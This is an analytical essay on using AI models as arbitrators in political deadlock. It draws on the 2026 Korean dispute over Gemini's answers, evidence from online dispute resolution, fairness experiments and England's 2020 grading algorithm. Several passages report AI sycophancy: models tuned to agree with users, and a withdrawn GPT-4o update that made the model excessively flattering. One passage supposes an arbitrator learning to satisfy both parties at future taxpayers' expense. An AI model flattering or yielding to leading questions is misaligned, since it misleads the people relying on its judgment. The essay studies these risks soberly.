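A dispute in South Korea in October 2026 showed how much depends on the question asked. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of the Prosecution Service and the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency to attend cabinet meetings, although the heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away. When the agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended on 20 October, the opposition objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president, his party or his officials.

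The next day the president posted answers from Google's Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini", Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. According to the answers, keeping the two chiefs out contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority. The answers also called the objection sophistry and warned that excluding investigators would leave them unaccountable, Lim (2026) reports in *Stop saying these things about AI*. Lim knew of no other head of state who had cited a chatbot to defend a government decision.

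Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and received a warning that it could make the agency look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared a similar warning and accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

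The argument soon spread to the president's criminal trials, which courts had suspended when he took office. The People Power Party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, reported Gemini's answer that the trials should of course resume. Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister, posted an answer that the president would eventually have to stand trial. Lee Jun-seok of the small Reform Party asked why the country should not simply replace its president with Gemini.

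The president replied on 22 October that he had already known the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics' case contradicted basic logic and facts. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, said the president had only checked the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

Some of these answers are compatible. The law may place the agency under the president, and its chief's presence in cabinet may still make people doubt its independence. The president asked about legal authority, while Kim asked about public confidence. In effect, the president presented a dispute of interests as a dispute of rights, in which a statute supported him. Gemini's answer to him may well have been legally correct without addressing the opposition's concern.

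A political lean at Google does not easily explain why the same system helped both sides. The questions probably explain much of the difference, though chance may have contributed. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can give different answers to identical questions. A politician can therefore easily repeat a question and post only the answer they want. If a model gives that answer three times in ten, a politician who asks five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

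Small changes in wording matter less than the Korean episode might suggest. Aldahoul and colleagues kept the policy questions in their survey prompts the same but varied the framing, such as whether the model was told to "pretend" or "imagine" it was a voter. Most models' answers stayed largely the same, with agreement averaging about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This test differs from the Korean episode, in which the politicians changed the question itself.

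### How far a model yields

The episode suggests that whoever writes the question can have more control over an answer than the developer does. But the developer largely determines how much control the questioner has. Lim points out that models tend to agree with users because developers tune them to satisfy users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company attributed the problem to giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made ordinary leading questions more effective, even though users had not changed how they asked them.

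A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose an AI arbitrator would set a school budget of *d* if it received a neutral question, while the wording of the actual question suggests a figure *q*. Its answer is

(1 − *k*) × *d* + *k* × *q*,

where *k* measures how far the model yields to the wording. Real models are less tidy than this. Let *d* be $500 million, and suppose that the low side would word the question to suggest $450 million and the high side $550 million.

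If *k* is 0.8, the answer is $460 million when the low side writes the question and $540 million when the high side does. Who writes the question therefore changes the answer by $80 million, while an update that raised the developer's default by $10 million would raise the answer by only $2 million. If *k* is 0.2, who writes the question changes the answer by $20 million, but the same update raises it by $8 million. A developer that makes its model resist leading questions, as most people would want, also gives its own default more influence over the answer.

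In South Korea, each side could ask Gemini its own question, and everyone could see that the answers differed. A formal arbitrator would normally receive one question, either agreed by the parties or written by the operator. The wording matters. In Crupi's proposed Senate panel, for instance, asking whether a budget substantially harms the minority is different from asking whether it treats the minority fairly. Parties that would never let their opponents choose the arbitrator might pay much less attention to who writes the question.

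The parties could instead submit two versions of the question and average the answers. In the example above, the average is $500 million whatever the value of *k*. Averaging removes the advantage of writing the question but does not change the developer's influence. If an update raised the default by $10 million, the average would still rise by $2 million when *k* is 0.8 and by $8 million when *k* is 0.2.

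Using several models would reduce dependence on one developer. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) recommends this for hard questions in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, her comments on the Korean case. She prefers independent models, ideally from different countries, and compares the practice to asking people from several academic fields. She also thinks leaders should say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. President Lee did better on this point than politicians who consult a chatbot privately. His post let opponents put different questions to the same system within days, and the public could see how readily its answers changed.

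## What online dispute resolution shows about losing parties

South Korea's opposition responded to President Lee's post by asking Gemini its own questions. A binding decision ends a deadlock only if the losing side eventually stops contesting it. The largest body of evidence on when losers stop comes from online dispute resolution (ODR), which handles claims, negotiation and decisions through an internet platform.

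In the systems described below, people made nearly all the decisions that required judgment, so the results show how losing parties respond to a procedure, not to an AI's verdict. Researchers have tested responses to AI verdicts separately in surveys and laboratory experiments.

### From complaint to decision

The usual ODR sequence has four steps. Software helps the complainant diagnose the problem, the two sides negotiate by message, a facilitator tries to bring them together, and if that fails, someone decides the case. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes a version without a facilitator. A buyer whose parcel has not arrived answers questions that screen out claims eBay does not cover, such as a change of mind. The buyer then suggests a remedy and writes to the seller through the site. If they have not solved the problem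 after three business days, the buyer can pass the case to eBay's staff, who decide within 48 hours whether to refund the price.

eBay automated one type of dispute almost completely. When a winning bidder does not pay, the seller reports it, and the software asks the bidder to pay, prove payment or request a cancellation. If the bidder does not reply, or the reply does not satisfy the seller, the seller can record a strike against the bidder, and too many strikes lead to suspension. The software grants every first appeal, and a member of staff reviews later ones. According to Del Duca and colleagues, tens of millions of disputes a year needed only tens of thousands of human interventions, or roughly one in a thousand. But the software did not weigh one side's case against the other's. It applied a fixed rule and let off everyone who appealed for the first time.

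British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body that replaced the courts for some civil disputes, uses all four steps.

| Step | eBay, buyer's claim | eBay, unpaid bid | Civil Resolution Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Software | Seller's report to the software | Software |
| Negotiation | The parties, by message | The parties, by message | The parties, by message |
| Facilitation | None | None | A human case manager |
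| Decision | eBay staff | Fixed rules, with staff for repeat appeals | A human tribunal member |

### eBay's losing buyers

Colin Rule directed online dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011 and had to justify its cost to executives. Satisfaction surveys were of little use because buyers were satisfied only if they won, so the company could raise its scores by paying more claims. Rule's team therefore looked at what buyers did after a dispute. He published the analysis, which covered many hundreds of thousands of accounts active in a particular month, in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012).

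The team calculated each account's activity ratio by dividing the buyer's total payments in the three months after that month by the total in the three months before. A buyer who spent $200 before and $220 afterwards has a ratio of 110 per cent. The team then compared buyers who had filed a dispute during the month with buyers who had not.

| Buyers | Activity ratio |
|---|---|
| Filed no dispute | about 108% |
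| Filed a dispute, all outcomes together | about 114% |
| Settled with the seller | about 117% |
| Won outright | about 114% |
| Lost | above 108% but below the winners |
| Still waiting after six weeks | below 108% |

eBay buyers who lost a dispute increased their spending by more than buyers who had never complained, though by less than winners did. Rule and his colleagues had expected the losers to spend less.

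Long delays seemed to discourage buyers more than losing did. Activity fell after filing only among buyers whose disputes lasted more than six weeks, and they made up less than 1 per cent of the accounts. Rule concluded that buyers value their time more than the small sums at stake, which fitted earlier feedback that they would rather lose quickly than wait. However, the slow cases may also have been the harder or more expensive ones, and a buyer whose money was tied up for half the follow-up period had less to spend.

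### Why losers may have stayed

Rule describes the comparison as a backward-looking A/B test, but nobody assigned buyers to disputes at random. Heavy spenders alone cannot explain the rise in activity, because it held for people who spent $100 a month as well as for those who spent over $1,000. New customers might explain it, because the rise was much stronger among buyers who had never filed a dispute before, and many of them were probably new customers whose spending would have grown anyway. Comparing losers with winners avoids part of this problem, because both groups had filed. On that comparison, losing reduced the growth in a buyer's activity by less than six percentage points.

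An average can also hide how many people left. For example, losers would have a ratio of 111 per cent if a tenth of them quit the site and the rest increased their spending by 23 per cent.

When a buyer wins a refund, the seller usually loses a sale, but Rule gives no figures for sellers' later activity. A seller who makes a living on eBay may keep using it after an unfair ruling because they would lose too much income by leaving. Buyers can shop elsewhere more easily, so their return is better evidence that they accepted the result. Even so, a collector may stay only because nobody else sells what they collect.

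The stakes were also small. According to Del Duca and colleagues, the average claim was about $75 for an item that did not arrive and $100 for one that did not match its description. eBay never repaid more than the purchase price, so a buyer whose new phone caught fire and burned the house would have had to sue for the damage to the house. A person who loses $75 once among many successful purchases has little reason to leave eBay.

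Rule also had a personal interest in the result, since he had built the system and, when the article appeared, was chief executive of Modria, a company that sold online dispute resolution. Outsiders could not check eBay's data. One of his findings suggests that the procedure itself mattered, because buyers who took their complaint to their credit card company instead showed no rise in activity, but those buyers may have already lost faith in eBay.

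### An online tribunal that people have to use

The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 to hear condominium disputes. It now also decides most small claims of up to C$5,000, some vehicle accident claims and other types of dispute. People who dislike the tribunal cannot easily go elsewhere. Shannon Salter, its former chair, explains in HiiL's *The Case of British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) that it has exclusive jurisdiction over its main types of case. A person can ask a court for an exemption, but almost nobody does.

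The Civil Resolution Tribunal closed 6,928 disputes in the year to March 2025, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). The parties resolved or withdrew 54 per cent of them, and 23 per cent went to a final decision. Another 16 per cent ended because someone, usually the respondent, did not take part or broke the rules. The tribunal declined to hear the remaining 7 per cent. People used its free diagnostic software, the Solution Explorer, 35,146 times that year, and only a quarter of those sessions led to a claim.

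The 54 per cent combines agreements with withdrawals, so it is not a settlement rate. The Civil Resolution Tribunal separates the two in its monthly statistics. In one month of 2026 it closed 548 small claims. Applicants withdrew 232 of them, and only 22 ended in a formal agreement. Many people withdraw because they have settled privately, but others may give up. The average dispute took 277 days in 2024/25, up from 150 two years earlier.

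A respondent's silence also does not show that they accept losing. In 2024/25 the tribunal made 1,009 default decisions against people who had not responded, generally assuming that they were liable. It also ruled on 83 requests to cancel default or similar decisions and granted 73, usually because the person had never received notice of the claim.

### Who answers the satisfaction survey

In the tribunal's 2024/25 survey, 80 per cent of participants said the tribunal had treated them fairly and 75 per cent would recommend it. But only 487 people replied to about 11,000 invitations, a response rate of 4 per cent. Of those who replied, 71 per cent had brought the claim and only 20 per cent were defending one.

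The published results do not separate winners from losers. The survey data would not allow a proper comparison anyway, because the tribunal surveys people in contested cases before they receive a final decision. The respondents include some people who lost by default, but nobody who argued a case to the end and lost. Their absence matters all the more because Rule had found at eBay that satisfaction closely followed the outcome.

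The monthly samples are also too small to show much. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* for December 2025 reports 44 responses, and an index of the tribunal's posts lists 36 for July 2026. If 80 per cent of 44 randomly chosen people said they were treated fairly, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. The tribunal's respondents chose whether to take part, so the true uncertainty is larger.

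The annual figures suggest that people can distinguish a slow process from an unfair one. Between 2022/23 and 2024/25, the share who thought the tribunal had handled their dispute in good time fell from 67 to 51 per cent, while the share who felt fairly treated fell only from 84 to 80. New claims rose by 13 per cent in the last of those years despite the longer waits. Growing use of eBay after a dispute might indicate trust, but the tribunal has exclusive jurisdiction, so its rise in claims may only mean that more people have disputes.

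There is little independent evidence, but it is more critical. *Civil Revolution* (Sykes, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 people who had used the tribunal. Thirteen made comments showing that they did not see it as neutral, and most of these complained that it favoured strata corporations, the bodies that run condominium buildings, over individual owners. The researchers had recruited some participants through an advocacy group for owners, so this figure probably overstates how common the complaint is. The comments also do not establish that the tribunal was biased. Still, a strata corporation may appear in many cases and an owner in only one, which is the same imbalance that Lemon's customers faced.

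Users who settled, and so had not lost, were the happiest in that survey. Of the 16 who settled by negotiation or with a case manager's help, 14 were satisfied. Of 21 people who had also been to court, 13 preferred the tribunal, most often because they had got a better result there.

### What losers did when they could refuse

Few people challenge the tribunal's decisions in court. In 2024/25, parties filed 33 applications for judicial review, equal to about 2 per cent of the 1,598 final decisions the tribunal made that year. The annual report summarises four court rulings from that year, two of which overturned the tribunal. In one, the tribunal had not adequately considered whether it needed a more thorough procedure, such as an oral hearing, to settle a key factual dispute. In the other, it had accepted that an inflatable hot tub was "patio furniture". The tribunal chose which rulings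 to include in its report, so they do not show how often challenges succeed.

A low rate of challenge is weak evidence that losers are content, because going to court over a few thousand dollars is expensive and judges give the tribunal considerable leeway. In *Macdonald v. The Owners, EPS 522* (2024), a man who had lost numerous complaints against his strata corporation lost again at the British Columbia Court of Appeal because the tribunal's decision was not "patently unreasonable", which is much harder to show than that the decision was wrong.

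An older rule, which the province has since repealed, gives a better measure. Anyone dissatisfied with a final decision on a small claim could cancel it by filing a notice of objection, and the parties could then start again in the Provincial Court. As Sykes and colleagues explain, the objector did not need a reason. In 2019/20 parties objected in 132 disputes, or 15 per cent of the small claims that the tribunal had decided after hearing both sides, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2019/2020 Annual Report* (2020). In 2024/25, without that right, they sought judicial review 18 times against 1,081 final decisions on small claims, or 1.7 per cent. People were about nine times as likely to challenge a decision when they could do so easily.

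The comparison is rough, because the cases and the tribunal's procedures changed between those years. The 2019/20 report also gave a much lower objection rate, 2.6 per cent of all completed small claims. But that total includes settlements, withdrawals and defaults, where the parties had no decision to reject or no right to reject it.

The 85 per cent who did not object were not necessarily content. Some may have thought a second hearing would cost more than the claim was worth. Others may not have known about their right to object. One person in the survey by Sykes and colleagues asked for a way to appeal a small-claims decision, apparently unaware that an easier one existed. Another had won, but the other side objected, and more than a year later this person was "back at square 1".

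Losing parties do not always obey the tribunal's order, even when they do not formally challenge it. Six of the 39 applicants in the survey had to start court proceedings to enforce an order they had obtained. That is a substantial number, particularly since some of the other 33 had settled or lost and had no order to enforce.

### When one side picks the provider

In domain-name arbitration, the complainant can choose which organisation handles the dispute, which neither eBay nor the tribunal allows. Since 1999, people who register addresses ending in .com have had to accept an arbitration policy from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. A trademark owner who believes that someone registered a name in bad faith can file a complaint with any of several approved providers. The provider then appoints one human panellist, unless either side asks for a panel of three.

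In *Fair.com?* (2001), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist compared outcomes across the providers. Complainants won about 82 per cent of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83 per cent at the National Arbitration Forum, but only 63 per cent at a smaller provider, eResolution. They filed most of their cases with the first two, and eResolution closed later that year. Geist suspected that competition for complainants' fees rewarded providers whose panellists ruled for complainants. He also found that complainants won 83 per cent of cases with one panellist but 60 per cent of cases with three, where the provider has less control over who sits on the panel.

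The International Trademark Association replied that many registrants never defend themselves. Complainants win most of those cases, and a registrant who ignores a complaint will not ask for three panellists either. This is a good explanation for the gap between small and large panels, but a weaker one for the gap between providers. If complainants won 95 per cent of undefended cases and 60 per cent of defended ones at both providers, win rates of 82 and 63 per cent would require 63 per cent of one provider's cases to be undefended and only 9 per cent of the other's. A difference that large seems unlikely, though the providers may also have received cases of different strength.

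The loser's cooperation is hardly necessary in this system. Unless the losing registrant files a lawsuit within ten business days, the company that registered the domain name transfers it to the complainant, whether or not the registrant thinks the panel was fair.

### When the likely loser can stay away

Traders did not have to respond to complaints sent through the European Union's online dispute resolution (ODR) platform, and most did not. Consumers could send complaints through the platform from 2016, but a case went further only if the consumer and trader agreed on a body to resolve it. The European Commission found that the platform had two to three million visits a year but that only about 200 cases a year reached an outcome through a dispute-resolution body. The EU closed the platform on 20 July 2025.

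Some traders may have settled with customers privately after receiving a complaint, so the 200 cases probably understate what the platform achieved. But a trader who expected to lose had little reason to take part. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has the same weakness because it also needs both sides' agreement.

### Compliance, acceptance and a divided legislature

A loser complies with a decision by doing what it requires, and accepts it by regarding it as legitimate. Most of the evidence from ODR concerns compliance. The old right of objection in British Columbia comes closest to measuring acceptance, because it gave losers a fairly cheap way to escape a decision and most did not use it. eBay's losing buyers are also some evidence of acceptance, since many could have shopped elsewhere. The low rate of judicial review and the transfer of domain names mainly show that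 the losers had no good alternative.

A legislature would have much more trouble enforcing a decision against the loser. eBay can suspend an account, and a court can enforce an order from the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Even if the losing party in a tied House could not block an AI's budget award, it could boycott the chamber to deny a quorum for other business, as Minnesota's Democrats did in 2025. It could also campaign against the award and, if it won the next election, repeal the law that made the award binding. The legislature could therefore keep working only if the losing party accepted the arrangement to some degree.

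Losing was easier to bear on eBay and at the tribunal because the stakes were low, but the stakes in a state budget are high. HiiL's case study recommends starting an ODR system with disputes that cause great inconvenience but have fairly low stakes. A legislature could follow this advice by letting an AI settle the timetable for committee hearings. Success there would reveal little about how a party would react to losing a decision on school funding.

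A legislature could easily meet the speed condition, because an AI system can produce an award in minutes. But eBay's buyers cared about speed partly because their time was worth more than the money in dispute, whereas a political party facing two years of cuts to its main programme would gladly wait six weeks for a better result.

The parties could also negotiate first, as they do in most ODR systems. Much of the goodwill in those systems came from people who settled, including the eBay buyers with the highest activity ratio. Members of a deadlocked legislature have usually already tried to settle and failed, so each decision by an AI arbiter could create a loser.

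Both parties would at least return for later disputes, like buyers who return to eBay, and might accept one defeat if they expected to win next time. Whether they expected that would depend on the early rulings. Even an arbitrator equally likely to favour either side has a one in sixteen chance of giving its first five rulings to the same party, and the other party would probably not attribute that to luck.

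A marketplace can also prevent either side from losing by refunding the buyer from its own funds and letting the seller keep the money. A legislature can do something similar by funding both parties' priorities and borrowing the difference. An AI arbitrator that learned to keep both parties satisfied might favour such budgets, at the expense of future taxpayers who had no part in the dispute.

Legislators could measure acceptance directly by copying British Columbia's old rule, which let either party easily cancel an award by objecting. At British Columbia's objection rate, a House that referred five disputes a year would see fewer than one objection a year. Losing parties would probably object far more often with a budget at stake. If they cancelled every important award, the AI would in practice be only a mediator.

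## Experiments on accepting decisions made by or with AI

Whether a losing party objects to an award depends partly on what it thinks of the procedure. Political scientists have studied this in elections and psychologists in courts. More recently, researchers have applied ideas from both fields to decisions made by or with AI, mostly by asking volunteers to read about a decision and rate it.

### Losers' consent and procedural justice

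Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who voted for the losing side to accept the result as legitimate. Christopher Anderson and colleagues used the term as the title of a 2005 book on elections. Losers usually trust the political system less than winners do, but they have reasons to accept defeat. They knew the rules beforehand, their party could watch the count, and they may win next time.

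The theory of procedural justice comes from the study of courts. In the 1970s the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker found that people judge an institution by its process as well as its results. People accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they think the process was fair, and researchers have since found the same in medicine and economics, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Later work, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, identified four features that make a process seem fair: people get a hearing, and the decider is neutral, treats them with respect and has trustworthy motives.

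An AI system can supply some of this. It can give people a hearing, at least in the sense of processing everything they submit. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds that each party in a fair trial must also be able to contest the other's evidence, and that measuring each side's speaking time is not enough. The American Arbitration Association's rules for its AI arbitrator already let each side answer the other. A system can also be neutral in the sense of treating both sides alike, though nobody can tell that from a single ruling.

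Showing respect is harder for an AI arbitrator. A language model can always be polite, but *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) points out that people may still feel that a program is treating them as a data point. Trust in the arbitrator's motives is harder still to establish. A losing party can judge a human arbitrator's motives by that person's career and conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has motives, but its developer and operator certainly do. A party that wonders about an AI arbitrator's motives will therefore soon ask about the company that built it.

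Experiments on procedural justice measure how fair a process seems to people, so a biased arbitrator can score as well as a fair one if nobody notices the bias.

### An AI that explains a defeat

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran a randomised experiment in which all 181 participants lost a vote. The researchers recruited American workers online, balancing liberals, moderates and conservatives. The participants voted on three proposals: to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to strongly prioritise domestic job applicants over foreign ones.

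The experiment had a two-by-two design. Some participants first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. After voting, some participants, whether or not they had been interviewed, saw a display of other participants. It placed each person along a line according to how strongly a language model predicted, from their interview, that they would support the proposal. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each for low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes. 42 people had both the interview and the display, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the display and 47 had neither.

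Everyone then read that the majority had voted the other way. The table gives the effect of each element, in standard deviations, on people who did not get the other.

| Outcome | Display | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about other participants | 1.42 | 0.29 |
| Understood the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Trusted the process | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Respected other participants | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Would abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 |
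| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Changed their support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Were curious about other participants | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| Would interact with other participants | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The display clearly raised trust and understanding. Its effects on feeling heard and on willingness to abide by the result were weaker (*p* = 0.06 for both), and it had no detectable effect on the last three outcomes. The interview made people feel heard but had little effect on their trust.

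Of the questions about abiding by the result, the closest to losers' consent was whether participants would adhere to decisions even if they disagreed with them. The display raised their stated willingness to do so by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, indistinguishable from zero. It helped people understand much better why they had lost, but may not have made them readier to comply.

The display also worked less well for people who had taken part in an interview, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, the display would probably do little for a political party, which is heavily invested in its budget.

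There had been no real majority, so the researchers drew a biased sample of the interviews to make the display match the announced result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd whose average predicted support was 41 out of 100, and opponents saw one with an average of 63. The researchers did not alter anyone's words or predicted support. One participant suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but believed the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The method was reasonable for an experiment, but an operator could use it on a real decision. By choosing which real people to show, the operator could make either side look like the majority and gain trust in the process.

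Participants believed that other people's votes had decided each question. The AI interviewed people, predicted their views and displayed them, but it did not choose between the two sides, so the experiment tests AI as an explainer, not an arbiter. In follow-up interviews, participants were willing to let AI collect and summarise opinions, but not make the final decision when the stakes were high. An AI arbitrator in a 67–67 House would also have no majority to cite, and even a majority did not satisfy one participant, who complained that majority support was "not a reason" and wanted to know whether the policy was good for business.

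### Human, automated and mixed decisions

Most experiments on AI deciders find that people consider a decision by AI alone less fair than one by a human, but that involving a human removes much or all of the difference. The largest, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), asked 7,651 people how fair they found decisions on bail, prison sentences and arbitration claims. In some cases a person decided alone and in others an algorithm did, while in the mixed procedure a person read the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. The mixed procedure closed the fairness gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. An earlier version of the research compared thorough and brief human reviews of the recommendation and found that a brief one was enough to close the gap, according to a seminar summary,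 NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The risk applies to AI arbitration, where an operator has little commercial reason to pay for a careful review if a human signature is enough to reassure the parties. The model's default can then become the decision issued under a person's name.

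Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people considered procedures fairest when a human always made their own analysis alongside the algorithm's. They had 1,598 Americans rate procedures for deploying police, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees, on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). This form of collaboration averaged 5.20, compared with 4.89 for a human working alone, 4.84 for a human who usually relied on the algorithm, and 4.64 for an algorithm alone. The gap between 4.89 and 4.84 could easily be chance, so participants rated a human who mostly followed the algorithm about as fair as one who worked alone.

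There is less evidence on political decisions. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 Germans about politicians choosing sites for wind turbines, either alone or with support from AI. Respondents rated how far each process took account of citizens, how fair and transparent it was, and how good its results were. Politicians alone scored slightly higher on the first measure, and the study detected no difference on the other two. Describing energy supply as a security threat did not noticeably change how people compared the two arrangements.

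The study built on a 2020 experiment in which Starke and Lünich asked 572 people about dividing the European Union's budget, a question much closer to the disputes of a deadlocked legislature. Respondents again saw little difference in process or results between politicians alone and politicians choosing among an AI's suggestions, but they tended to regard a budget set by AI alone as illegitimate.

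Findings on mixed decisions differ. Lünich and colleagues cite work by Newman and colleagues in which people rated purely human decisions above mixed ones. They also cite a survey in which only about 15 per cent of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions at all. People may dislike the general idea of using AI in political decisions more than a particular process in which politicians stay in charge.

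### Hearings, reasons and accuracy

If parties wanted an AI to decide without a human, other features of the procedure might make up some of the difference. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) described cases that a fictional man always lost. He was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans rated an algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower than a human's on a seven-point scale. In the second, which used only the bail case, 5,086 people rated it 0.58 points lower.

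In the second experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and a decision whose logic anyone could follow raised it by 0.30, with no clear difference in either effect between human and algorithm. A hearing before the algorithm consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed the words. The two effects add up to 0.59 points, so an algorithm that offers both should seem about as fair as a human judge who offers neither. A human judge who offers both would still seem fairer than the algorithm.

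The type of dispute mattered more than the type of decider. With a human decider, the average rating was about 3.6 for the camera refund, 4.6 for bail and 5.0 for the sentence. The retailer's terms required arbitration in the refund case, which may explain why people considered it unfair whoever decided it. They may also have believed that the camera was damaged.

Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, ran experiments with 4,250 participants on three kinds of public decision and found that giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. But language models can easily write plausible reasons for almost any award, so a party may find a biased award easier to accept because it is well explained.

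Researchers disagree about how much of the fairness gap comes from doubts about accuracy. In the robot-judge experiments, Chen and colleagues found that people's beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether the decider understood the person whose case was being decided or gave him a voice. They suggest that better evidence of an algorithm's accuracy might eventually narrow the gap. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people's dislike of purely automated decisions remained almost unchanged after accounting for perceived accuracy.

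The disagreement matters less for a deadlocked legislature than it seems to, because an AI arbitrating between competing interests could not build the record of accuracy that might persuade its critics. Researchers can check whether a defendant on bail fled, but no later event shows that $500 million was the right school budget.

### Rating a defeat and suffering one

These experiments reveal more about onlookers than about losers.

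| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 7,651 | Fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions | Other people |
| Lünich and colleagues | 1,205 | Legitimacy of decisions on wind-power sites | Nobody in reality; the results are averages over all respondents |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | 1,598 | Fairness of procedures | Nobody; participants saw no outcomes |
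| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 1,710 and 5,086 | Fairness of the procedure | A fictional man, in every case |
| Fulay and colleagues | 181 | Trust, understanding and willingness to abide | Every participant, in a simulated vote |

Only Fulay and colleagues put participants themselves on the losing side, and they had no winners for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the display reassures losers in particular or makes everyone trust the process more. The robot-judge experiments also lack this comparison, because John Smith never won. Nobody in any of these experiments stood to lose a real budget, job or prison term.

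The distinction matters because people often judge a decision differently when it burdens them. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 per cent accept one within 500 metres of their home.

### England's exam grades

In August 2020, pupils in England rejected grades that an algorithm had given them. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have earned and ranked the pupils. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected many of those grades to be too generous and adjusted them with a statistical model that used no modern AI.

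For A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places, the model kept each school's ranking of its pupils in each subject. It then gave the school roughly the spread of grades that its pupils had earned in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted for the current pupils' results in earlier exams. In larger classes, the model did not use the teachers' own grades.

When pupils received their results on 13 August, about 39 per cent of the grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. A brilliant pupil at a school with weak past results could do especially badly, because the school's record left few top grades to award. Where five or fewer pupils took a subject, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades, and private schools had more of these small classes. The share of top grades (A and A*) rose by almost five percentage points at private schools, compared with about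 two at state comprehensives.

Pupils protested in the streets, and some of their signs and chants were against the algorithm. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual gave in and awarded every pupil the teachers' grade, unless the model's was higher.

The pupils rebelled even though the model had awarded more top grades than pupils had earned in 2019. Exam boards had also used statistics for years to keep national results steady, with little protest. In 2020, however, pupils could compare the model's grade with the one their own teachers had given them. A party that loses before an AI arbitrator will rarely know what a different decider would have awarded, so it may be less angry even if the bias against it is just as large.

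Human involvement did not make the model acceptable either. Teachers had supplied every ranking, yet pupils saw the results as the work of an algorithm. This does not contradict the finding that a nominal human reviewer makes a decision seem fairer, because in England the formula determined the final grades after teachers had ranked the pupils. But the participants in the experiments were onlookers, and a brief human check of each grade probably would not have satisfied pupils who had just lost a university place.

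Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analyse government use of AI as a form of delegation, and ask whether people can understand the decisions, whether they can contest them and whether the government can reverse the delegation. The grades produced by England's model were hard to contest, because Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams two days after the results and suspended them within hours. The delegation was easy to reverse, since the teachers' grades were already on file and could replace the model's at once. A legislature that rejected an AI's budget would have no substitute ready and would be deadlocked again.

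### Whether acceptance survives knowing the developer

What people say about a decision may not predict how they act. Buyers who lost disputes on eBay said in surveys that they were dissatisfied but kept spending, while pupils in England had shown little interest in grading statistics until the statistics lowered their grades. Choices and ratings can also conflict within one experiment. In a laboratory study of redistribution, more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decider. They rated the algorithm's decisions as fair as the human's but were less satisfied with them. A half-point gap on a fairness scale is therefore not enough to predict whether a party would boycott the chamber.

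None of these experiments varied who had built the system, so they cannot show whether people would still accept its decisions if they knew. In the interviews by Fulay and colleagues, though, one person wanted to know how the AI had been programmed, and another worried that it might lean ideologically. In the Korean dispute over Gemini's answers, Na Kyung-won blamed the president's question rather than Google, but nobody had lost a binding decision. A party that had just lost its school budget would have strong reason to investigate the developer, and would probably find something to object to, such as a donation, a government contract or an executive's old remarks.

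To test this with real stakes, researchers could recruit committed supporters of two parties, pair them off and give each pair money to divide between causes the parties favour. An AI arbitrator would choose between their final offers. The researchers would use disputes on which the model rules each way about half the time, so that chance would largely determine who lost and the losers would otherwise resemble the winners.

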